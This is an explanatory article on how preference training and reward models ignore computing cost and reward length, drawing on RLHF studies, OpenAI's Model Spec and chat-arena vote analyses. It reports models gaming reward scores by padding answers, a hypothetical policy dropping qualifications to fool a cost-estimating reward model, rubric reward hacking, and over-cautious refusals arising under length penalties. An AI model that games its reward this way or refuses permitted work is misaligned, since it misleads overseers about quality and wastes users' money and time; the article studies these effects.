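# How preference training that ignores computing cost shapes language models

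## How ratings become rewards, and where cost drops out

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. They then train it further on judgements of its answers. Much of this second stage relies on preference data, or records of which of two or more answers to a prompt somebody judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to the widely used DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models.

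An answer's inference cost is the computation, money, energy or time used to produce it, excluding what was used to train the model. Two answers to the same question can differ in inference cost by a factor of a hundred. In cost-blind rating, a person compares only the finished texts and may not know which had the higher inference cost. In cost-aware rating, the person sees the price, energy use or computation behind each answer before choosing. The model learns from whichever answer wins, so if a slightly better answer wins at ten times the price, training pushes the model towards the expensive answer.

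### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and the model produces two answers, one two sentences long and the other five paragraphs long. A rater (a paid annotator, a voting user or sometimes another model) reads them side by side and picks the longer one. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice.

To collect this kind of data for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, so rankings can be converted into the same form as two-way choices.

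People are far too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

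P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores two points higher, to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the result. The scores have no natural zero and aren't measured in money. A reward model fitted to choices that ignored computing cost may rank answers very well, but its scores don't show how many tokens or cents one more point is worth.

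The language model in training is now called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left to itself, the policy would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting:

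maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the copy from which training started. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty depends on this difference in probabilities, not on how much computation the policy uses. A thousand-token answer incurs no penalty if the reference would have given every token the same probability, while a short answer can incur a large one if the policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference does.

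Two common variants have the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so if the labels don't reflect computing cost, the training signal doesn't either. A verifiable reward replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes tests. Unless developers add a term for computing cost, a correct answer gets the same reward after a hundred tokens as after a hundred thousand. These checks suit mathematics, logic and competitive programming, but Wang and colleagues point out that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging, so developers still need raters for that.

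### What raters see and are told

In a November 2022 announcement, OpenAI summarised its instruction to the ChatGPT trainers as ranking responses by quality. It did not define quality or state whether the trainers saw a price, a token count or a running time. The announcement therefore cannot establish that the ratings ignored computing cost, though nothing in it suggests otherwise.

OpenAI acknowledged early on that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which skewed the labels, and training had run into over-optimisation, which comes from pushing too hard on an imperfect score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how optimising a learned reward first improves what developers care about and then makes it worse, even as the score keeps climbing. It gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example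 of text that scores well without helping more. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, because the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong target.

OpenAI gave no figures for how much each cause contributed to the verbosity. People could observe the verbosity in the trained model, but the announcement includes no experiment linking it to the trainers' earlier choices. Later researchers measured how much of the growth in length comes from the reward.

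By 2024 OpenAI had written down some of its expectations about response length. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) OpenAI said it intended to use it as guidelines for researchers and for the AI trainers who work on RLHF. One default in the first draft was to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

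In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave reasons for both longer and shorter answers. Thoroughness, willingness to take on laborious tasks and a preference for immediately usable work, such as a complete email or code that runs, favour longer answers. Hard token limits favour shorter ones, as does a preference for avoiding uninformative or redundant text, which wastes users' time in waiting and reading and wastes developers' money, since they generally pay by the token. In an example elsewhere in the document, a user asks for the capital of France. The approved answer is one sentence naming Paris, and the disapproved one is a short paragraph about French culture that names Paris at the end.

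A trainer who followed this guidance would not simply reward length, and would even have a financial reason to prefer brevity. But in the length passage, money is only an argument against text with nothing in it. The passage gives a trainer no way to handle cases where an extra eight hundred tokens improve the answer slightly but cost more than the improvement is worth, and no price to use in weighing the two.

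The Model Spec does not establish whether trainers saw any figures on computing cost. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, not an account of how models are trained. It also says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. A company can therefore have a written preference for efficiency while its ratings favour long answers. The same post refers to a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. That bears on the suspicion that a company paid by the token might want long answers, but a model can become wasteful without anyone intending it.

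The wording on length dates from October 2025 and may no longer be current. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company had dropped most of its style rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. If so, it matters more whether people consider how much computing a response takes when they form those preferences.

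Open datasets show the rater's task in more detail. HelpSteer3-Preference, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2025, contains 40,476 samples labelled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For each sample, annotators compared two responses to the same prompt and rated them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also declare neither response valid. They wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words, and could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models for help. Three to five people judged each sample independently.

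Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores for each sample that agreed most closely, discarded samples where those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average of the three scores for each remaining sample. They kept samples with a rounded average of zero in the public release but did not use them to train reward models. Agreement among the remaining scores was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), but discarding outliers and disputed samples is bound to raise that figure.

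This description of the procedure mentions neither price nor computation. Annotators also worked from fuller written guidelines, built on those of an earlier Nvidia dataset. The special instructions that the paper spells out concern the text itself. Annotators of multilingual samples penalised answers in the wrong language, and annotators of code checked whether it followed established style and had enough comments to be readable. Comments make code easier to maintain, so a rater who rewards them may be judging quality correctly, but the paper describes no instruction to consider the extra tokens they use.

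### Four costs behind one answer

"Cost" has so far stood for several things that behave differently on a rater's screen. For a single answer, a rough account would be:

cost ≈ (visible tokens + hidden tokens) × price per token + tool charges

Visible length is the part of an answer's computing cost that raters can judge for themselves. Long answers take longer to read, so an annotator with a hundred more samples to get through has some reason to resent them. If OpenAI's diagnosis of ChatGPT was right, that resentment influenced raters less than how complete a long answer seemed. At launch, ChatGPT had no hidden reasoning and didn't call tools, so the visible text was a fairly good guide to an answer's computing cost.

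That stopped being true when models began to produce hidden reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer, which the rater usually does not see. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says it does not show this reasoning to users or developers, except potentially in summary, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. Providers generally still bill for it. An answer of 50 visible tokens may follow 5,000 hidden ones, in which case the rater sees about 1% of what the model wrote.

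The style guidance can encourage models to move their reasoning into hidden messages. The same document ranks a good answer followed by an explanation above visible reasoning followed by the same answer, but it makes allowance for visible reasoning on hard problems when a model cannot reason in hidden messages. This is sensible for readers, who mostly want the answer first. However, a trainer applying the guidance to a model with hidden reasoning would prefer the direct answer, even though the reasoning behind it still uses compute.

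Larger models use more computation per token. As a rule of thumb, a conventional model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for every token it writes. The 17 models that wrote responses for HelpSteer3-Preference ranged from Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to Nvidia's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion, and each prompt went to two different models. If Gemma and Nemotron were paired and each wrote 400 tokens, the answers would look similar in length on the screen, but Nemotron's would have taken about 170 times as much arithmetic.

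The last part is tool calls, which a model may make to search the web, run code or query a database before it answers. Using the tool may cost money, and its output goes back into the conversation, where the model has to process it before continuing. A rater may see a citation in the answer, or no sign that a tool was used.

A rater chatting with a live model can notice hidden reasoning, a large model or a string of tool calls as a wait. Waiting time is a poor measure of computation, since a busy server can cause the same delay as a long calculation. Annotators of stored answers don't experience the wait at all. Wang and colleagues reused responses from an earlier dataset, so every response was available to annotators immediately, however long it had taken to generate.

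### Leaving cost out, and taking length for quality

Two errors can make a model trained on ratings write too much. The first is leaving computing cost out of the reward. Even when raters judge quality correctly, the model then learns to use more computation until they can perceive no further gain in quality. The second is length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher than their content merits.

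An invented example shows omission on its own. Let the quality of an answer of n tokens be 10(1 − e^(−n/200)), which rises quickly at first and then flattens out just below 10. Let each token cost 0.01 in the same units. The net value of the answer is then

10(1 − e^(−n/200)) − 0.01n

and it is greatest where one more token adds exactly as much quality as it costs. Setting the slope of the quality curve, 0.05e^(−n/200), equal to 0.01 gives n = 200 × ln 5, or about 322 tokens.

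| Tokens | Quality | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 322 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the user gets an excellent answer that is worth slightly less than it cost. A reward that ignores cost still scores it higher than the 322-token answer. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with quality as the score, they pick the 1,000-token answer about 87% of the time, correctly judging it better. If they chose by net value, they would pick the shorter answer about 99% of the time.

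The KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct it. For the objective given earlier, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model writes the 322-token answer 90% of the time and the 1,000-token answer 10% of the time, using quality as the reward with β at 1 raises the long answer's share from 10% to 43%. With β at 0.5, the share reaches 84%. If the reward is net value instead of quality and β is 1, the share drops below 0.1%.

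If the reward only omits computing cost, the pressure toward longer answers eventually fades. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds less than 0.07 to quality, and raters would prefer the longer answer only about 52% of the time. If the reward also includes a length bias of, say, 0.002 per token regardless of content, the longer answer wins about 89% of comparisons. Adding another 1,000 tokens wins nearly as often, and the reward keeps rising with length because the bonus has no limit.

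Showing raters an answer and a copy padded with text that adds nothing could tell the errors apart. Raters who merely ignore computing cost should be indifferent to the padding or mildly annoyed at having to read it, while those with a length bias should prefer the padded version. OpenAI's remark about answers that "look more comprehensive" is some evidence of length bias, but it is inconclusive because longer answers often are more comprehensive.

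The remedies also differ. Removing the 0.002 bonus from the biased reward leaves the plain quality curve, which still ranks 1,000 tokens above 322 because it doesn't include a price. Charging the true price of 0.01 while leaving the bonus in place works better in this example, giving a preferred length of about 367 tokens, which is 45 too long. It works well only because the bonus is small compared with the price. If the bonus per token were larger than the price per token, the reward would keep rising with length even after the price was charged.

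The general idea is older than its application to tokens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so gaining more of one eventually means giving up some of another. The paper proves that as the machine keeps improving its objective, it drives the omitted attributes down to their lowest possible levels, because any resources used for them could go to the included ones. It also gives conditions under which the person's overall welfare then falls without limit. It proposes either having the objective refer to the whole state of the world or letting the person revise the objective as the consequences appear.

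Preference training fits this picture fairly well, with quality included in the objective and compute use left out. The least realistic assumption is that optimisation goes on indefinitely. Real training runs end, KL penalties hold the policy near its starting point, token limits cut answers off, and past some length raters can no longer tell the difference. The theorem is a good reason to expect compute use to drift upwards when the reward ignores it, but it gives no estimate of how far.

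### What a reward model can learn about cost

A developer could show raters the computing cost of each answer. If the raters carefully marked down answers that weren't worth their cost, the labels would reflect that cost. But whether the reward model also learns to account for it depends on the model's input, which is normally only the prompt and the answer.

Suppose a model produces two answers that match word for word, A after 200 hidden tokens and B after 20,000. A rater who sees both token counts sensibly prefers A. But the reward model sees only the prompt and the answer, so r(x, A) equals r(x, B), and the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the reward model's parameters are. Training on this pair therefore doesn't change the reward model.

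In practice, answers rarely match word for word, and a reward model can detect any computing cost that affects the text. Visible length is fully detectable because the tokens can be counted. A tool call may leave a citation, or a fact too recent for the model to have learned in training. Large models may have a recognisable style. Hidden reasoning leaves the least evidence, perhaps only a correct answer to a hard question. From these clues, a reward model can at best estimate the average computing cost of answers that look like the one it is scoring.

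A reward model that estimates computing cost from an answer's appearance can go wrong once a policy trains against it. Suppose that answers with long hidden reasoning tend to contain careful qualifications, and that raters who consider computing cost often mark such answers down. The reward model may learn to treat qualifications as a sign of heavy computation. A policy can then raise its score by dropping the qualifications while still using 20,000 hidden tokens, which gives the user a worse answer without reducing the computation. This example is hypothetical, but it requires only that qualifications correlate with lower ratings in the labels and that the policy can drop them without reasoning less.

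Ratings alone can reliably train a model to limit only the visible length of its responses, and only if raters take length into account. For any other computation, someone has to measure it while the policy runs and either give the figure to the reward model as an additional input or subtract it from the reward model's score.

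## Length as a source of reward in three preference datasets

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that preference training made small models write more, although ratings could in principle teach a model to be brief. Researchers had already noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the reward gained in training came from the added length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 answers and their scores from a reward model trained on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

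### Three datasets, one training method

Singhal and colleagues worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's openly released model, and used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions. The Stack dataset has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A model wrote both replies in each pair under contrasting prompts, for instance with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the labels are based on those prompts rather than on anyone's judgment of the replies.

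For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The policy started as a Llama model already fine-tuned on example answers. PPO raised the mean answer length from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers had set a limit of 256 tokens, which the Stack policy reached and the WebGPT policy approached, so both might have produced longer answers without it.

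Two of the published WebGPT samples show some of what the extra tokens contained. One question asks which of four mixtures a magnet will separate. Before training, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then used most of a paragraph to discuss the other three options. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory, while the trained model wrote a long paragraph that ended by attributing it mostly to "choice and comfort". A rater would have good reason to prefer the longer answer about the magnet, but much less reason to prefer the longer one about the bed.

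### Reward gains at a fixed length

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores before and after training within each bucket. They averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, and divided the result by the overall gain in reward.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 answers are short and score 0 before training, while the other 10 are long and score 1. After training, 10 are short and score 0.1, while 90 are long and score 1.1. The mean score rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1.0. But answers of any given length improve by only 0.1, so 11% of the gain remains when length is held fixed. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

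On WebGPT the share that remained was 2%. It was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

The WebGPT figure is imprecise because few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy's answers closer to their starting lengths. The shares for WebGPT and RLCD were still low, at 15% and 19%, while Stack's was 57%. Stack's higher share may partly reflect the token limit, since a policy that starts near the limit can't gain much by writing more.

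The method attributes to length anything that only longer answers contain, including explanations that need 200 tokens, so a low share doesn't mean the added text was worthless. On two datasets, the policy earned most of its reward by moving to longer answers, but the method doesn't measure how many of those answers deserved their higher scores.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward model and trained policies on a formula that ignores content:

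reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length L earned a reward of 1, and an answer half or one and a half times that length earned 0.5. L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The usual KL penalty still applied.

The researchers compared policies using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators chose between two answers to each of 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with mean answer lengths in brackets.

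| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so any difference between the learned reward and the length formula was too small to detect in this test. In the simulated annotators' judgments, training a reward model on thousands of human comparisons had almost no detectable benefit over rewarding a target length.

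The other two rows rule out the simplest explanation, that the annotators just picked the longer answer. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers gave no advantage, with a mean of 141 tokens, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would incur a large penalty, so adding plausible description would be an easier way to reach the target length. If so, the length-only policy improved because the starting model could already elaborate but had been writing too little.

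### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They omitted long outputs, replacing any answer more than 24 tokens above roughly the starting average with a random one from the same batch.
- They penalised length. An answer at the starting average kept its score, and one twice as long lost one standard deviation of the batch's scores.
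- They rescaled the reward, subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation.

Every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, where it cut the mean answer length from 94 tokens to 72, and omitting long outputs worked only on WebGPT. In the other runs with these two methods, the reward did not rise. The stronger KL penalty nearly halved answer length on WebGPT but left RLCD answers slightly longer than under standard PPO, at 97 tokens.

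The WebGPT results are the most relevant to computing use. Rescaling the reward cut the mean answer length from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated annotators still preferred the shorter answers to those from standard PPO 49% of the time. They detected no benefit from the roughly one hundred extra tokens per answer. On Stack and RLCD, though, all the successful changes to PPO did worse than standard PPO, winning between 41% and 46% of comparisons.

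### Balancing the preference data

Since changes to PPO had limited effect, Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward model. They generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between the answers' reward scores and their lengths. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that the score rose in a straight line with length.

The researchers then balanced the training data. For each length difference, such as about 20 tokens, they discarded surplus pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, so length no longer predicted which answer was preferred. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher, from 61.5% to 52.6%. With about 1,600 held-out pairs, 52.6% is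 only around two standard errors above chance.

That fall may mean that the original reward model had learned little except length. The researchers found some support for this by tracking how confidently the model separated the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap in scores stayed close to zero. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and the great majority of its confident mistakes came from doing so. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

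The fall could also mean that balancing removed useful information. If longer answers to open-ended questions tend to cover more, length is a valid clue to which answer people will choose, and a model without that clue should predict their choices less well. Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

Neither reading fits all the numbers. A rule that always picks the longer answer is right on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs. The original reward model beat that rule by about six points, so it had learned more than length. The balanced model did worse than the rule. When the researchers added artificial pairs in which a real answer to the question beat an answer to some other question, the correlation with length fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. This suggests that much of the original model's reliance on length didn't help it predict what people chose.

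The Stack results are the best evidence that RLHF doesn't have to lengthen answers. Balancing cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. The policy trained on the balanced reward averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy lost to standard PPO. The researchers reported no balanced policy for WebGPT.

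The direction of the length bias also depends on what the labels measure. Short refusals are usually harmless, and a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness alone had a correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against that model didn't lengthen answers.

### What follows about raters who don't see cost

Of the three datasets, only WebGPT offers evidence on whether people who never see the computing bill always choose longer answers, because it is the only one in which people directly compared answers. Stack Exchange users voted on answers written by other people, which required no model inference, and RLCD had no raters. The preference for length was weakest in WebGPT, where the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs, compared with 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD.

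The raters' preference for longer answers was mild compared with the length bias in the reward model. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer in about 56% of pairs, but the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length of the three reward models. A win rate and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but much of the bias seems to have entered when the reward model learned to score answers from noisy choices. Showing raters a price might have changed some close decisions without removing that part of the bias.

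Another weakness is that the models used as simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, in which case the win rates would overstate how much both kinds of training improved the answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias and therefore gave the models' judgements less weight than the other measurements.

The experiments establish length bias in the reward models, most directly through cases where the models confidently preferred longer answers that the preference data marked as worse. Nobody in the study saw a price, token count or energy figure, so the experiments can't establish how often a WebGPT rater would have accepted a shorter answer after seeing those figures for the longer one.

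### Newer reward models

The bias is much weaker in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four strong recent models and one from 2023. For each of 512 general-purpose prompts, they generated 64 answers and measured the correlation between score and length. The correlation was 0.17 for the older model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer four. The earlier range, from 2023, was 0.55 to 0.72, but the comparison is rough because the prompts and the model writing the answers were different.

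Correlations calculated across all prompts together are even higher. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models. These correlations mix differences between questions with differences between answers, and questions that need long answers may also get higher scores. RLHF depends more on the comparison within a prompt, because the policy determines only the answer.

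Fein and colleagues also ran a test similar to the padding test described earlier. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a model rewrite them to be two to three times as long, and checked whether the reward models still scored them above a wrong solution of ordinary length. Padding raised the older model's success rate from about 50% to 84%, but lowered the rate for the four newer models by between 8 and 25 percentage points. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and had apparently gone too far, so that a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. A general penalty on length also doesn't weigh the computation that extra tokens use against what they add.

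Training against one of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, increases length by a modest percentage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against it, and mean length rose from 192 tokens to 204. They limited answers to 256 tokens during training, which may have held growth down. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the same reward model with two larger policies that reason before answering, and lengths rose by 10% to 11%. Because their outputs were already long, this added 415 tokens per answer for one model and 628 for the other, more than the length of an entire answer in the 2023 experiments. These counts include reasoning tokens, so we can't tell from them how much the visible answers grew.

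Other recent rewards still lengthen answers about as much as earlier ones did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined policies trained against checklists of what a good answer should contain or avoid. Length correlated strongly with satisfying the items that require content, but hardly at all with satisfying those that prohibit it. A longer answer has more chances to mention the required content, though the paper doesn't claim to have shown that the checklists caused the growth. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and financial questions roughly doubled in length or more with every automated grader it tried, in runs without an effective KL penalty. Its data aren't enough to tell how much of the added text was useful detail and how much was padding.

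| Experiment | Mean length before | Mean length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | +130% |
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | +27% |
| Singhal and colleagues, RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | +59% |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | +6% |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 3,792 tokens | 4,207 tokens | +11% |
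| Weng and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | 6,571 tokens | 7,199 tokens | +10% |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, main run | 2,086 characters | 5,778 characters | +177% |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, health questions | 2,067 characters | 3,444 characters | +67% |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, legal questions | about 1,900 tokens | about 4,900 tokens | +158% |
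| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, financial questions | about 2,400 tokens | about 4,900 tokens | +104% |

Training against a learned preference model can still make answers much longer. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers under ordinary PPO approached the maximum length the model could generate. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods whose answers reach 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round of training against a preference model, while win rates adjusted for length stop improving.

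Later work also suggests that the length penalty has drawbacks. When Lamparth and colleagues added one to their own training, the mean response length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, although the size of that drop is uncertain with only four runs per setting. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. They suspect that the penalty reduced hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, but they didn't test this directly. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who applied the 2023 penalty to three newer models and found that quality still declined late in training, with over-cautious refusals replacing verbosity.

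Preference training can improve answers without making them longer, at least in creative writing and on difficult open-ended prompts. Weng and colleagues gave extra weight to shorter answers only when those answers already scored above average for their prompt. The resulting policies wrote answers about 25% shorter on average than the starting model's, yet kept between 98% and 102% of the quality gain from ordinary training, averaged over three benchmarks. Most of that gain was in creative writing and difficult open-ended prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1. Scores for following precise instructions fell with or without the length control.

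## What voters on public chat arenas reward when they cannot see cost

Most of the length measurements so far came from reward models and automated judges. Public chat arenas instead collect choices from people, who ask their own questions. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months* that its visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026.

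### How style control works

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation out of the vote, but it also removes the voter's best clue to price. Someone who knows that one model costs ten times as much as another can't take that into account without the names, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings. Voters can still see an answer's length and formatting.

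Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the one developers use for reward models, except that each language model gets a single strength, β, instead of a score for every answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

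For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in length affects the vote, and the regression estimates it together with the strengths. Headers, bold text and lists each have their own z and γ. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a similar length correction.

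Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In half of them both write 200 tokens, and A wins 57%. In the other half A writes 200 tokens and B writes 600, and A wins 45%. A's overall win rate is 51%, so plain Bradley-Terry gives it a lead of just 0.04 in strength. When the regression includes length, the battles at equal length give a gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. In the other battles z is −0.5, and a γ of about 0.97 accounts for the drop to 45%. A now ranks clearly ahead, because the regression attributes B's extra wins to length.

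That result is right if B was padding its answers. If B wrote 600 tokens only when a question needed them, its wins were deserved and the correction is unfair.

Style control also doesn't adjust for computation. If B generates 20,000 hidden tokens and then writes as many visible tokens as A, z is zero, and B's rating still reflects any improvement from the hidden tokens in full.

### Length in the arena's votes

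Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had much smaller effects. When they controlled for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. The two models that fell are small versions of larger ones, so voters who prefer longer answers don't always favour the more expensive one.

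In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published newer coefficients in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after adding tone and emoji counts. The coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers, and no other feature exceeded 0.043 in either direction. Between evenly matched models, a one-unit advantage in normalised length would raise the win rate from 50% to 56%, and a one-unit advantage in headers would raise it to 51%. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

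A real difference in quality can easily outweigh a bias of that size, but a reward model trained on such votes may exaggerate the bias, as happened with WebGPT.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. Arena still uses the method, and LMArena has released the code. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, with entries up to 26 October 2026, lists several later changes, but no revised length coefficient and no term for price, waiting time or hidden tokens. In August 2025 the company made plain Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chat sessions. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered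 earlier in the chat, and it added a term for each bias.

### Scale AI's Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that does include waiting time. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a chat application where registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing any answer. If the user accepts, the current model and an opponent respond at the same time, with both names hidden. The user then picks one or rates both as good or both as bad.

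An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures don't add up to 100% because some votes were ties. If it made no difference which answer was on the left, about 13% of these comparisons were ties and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

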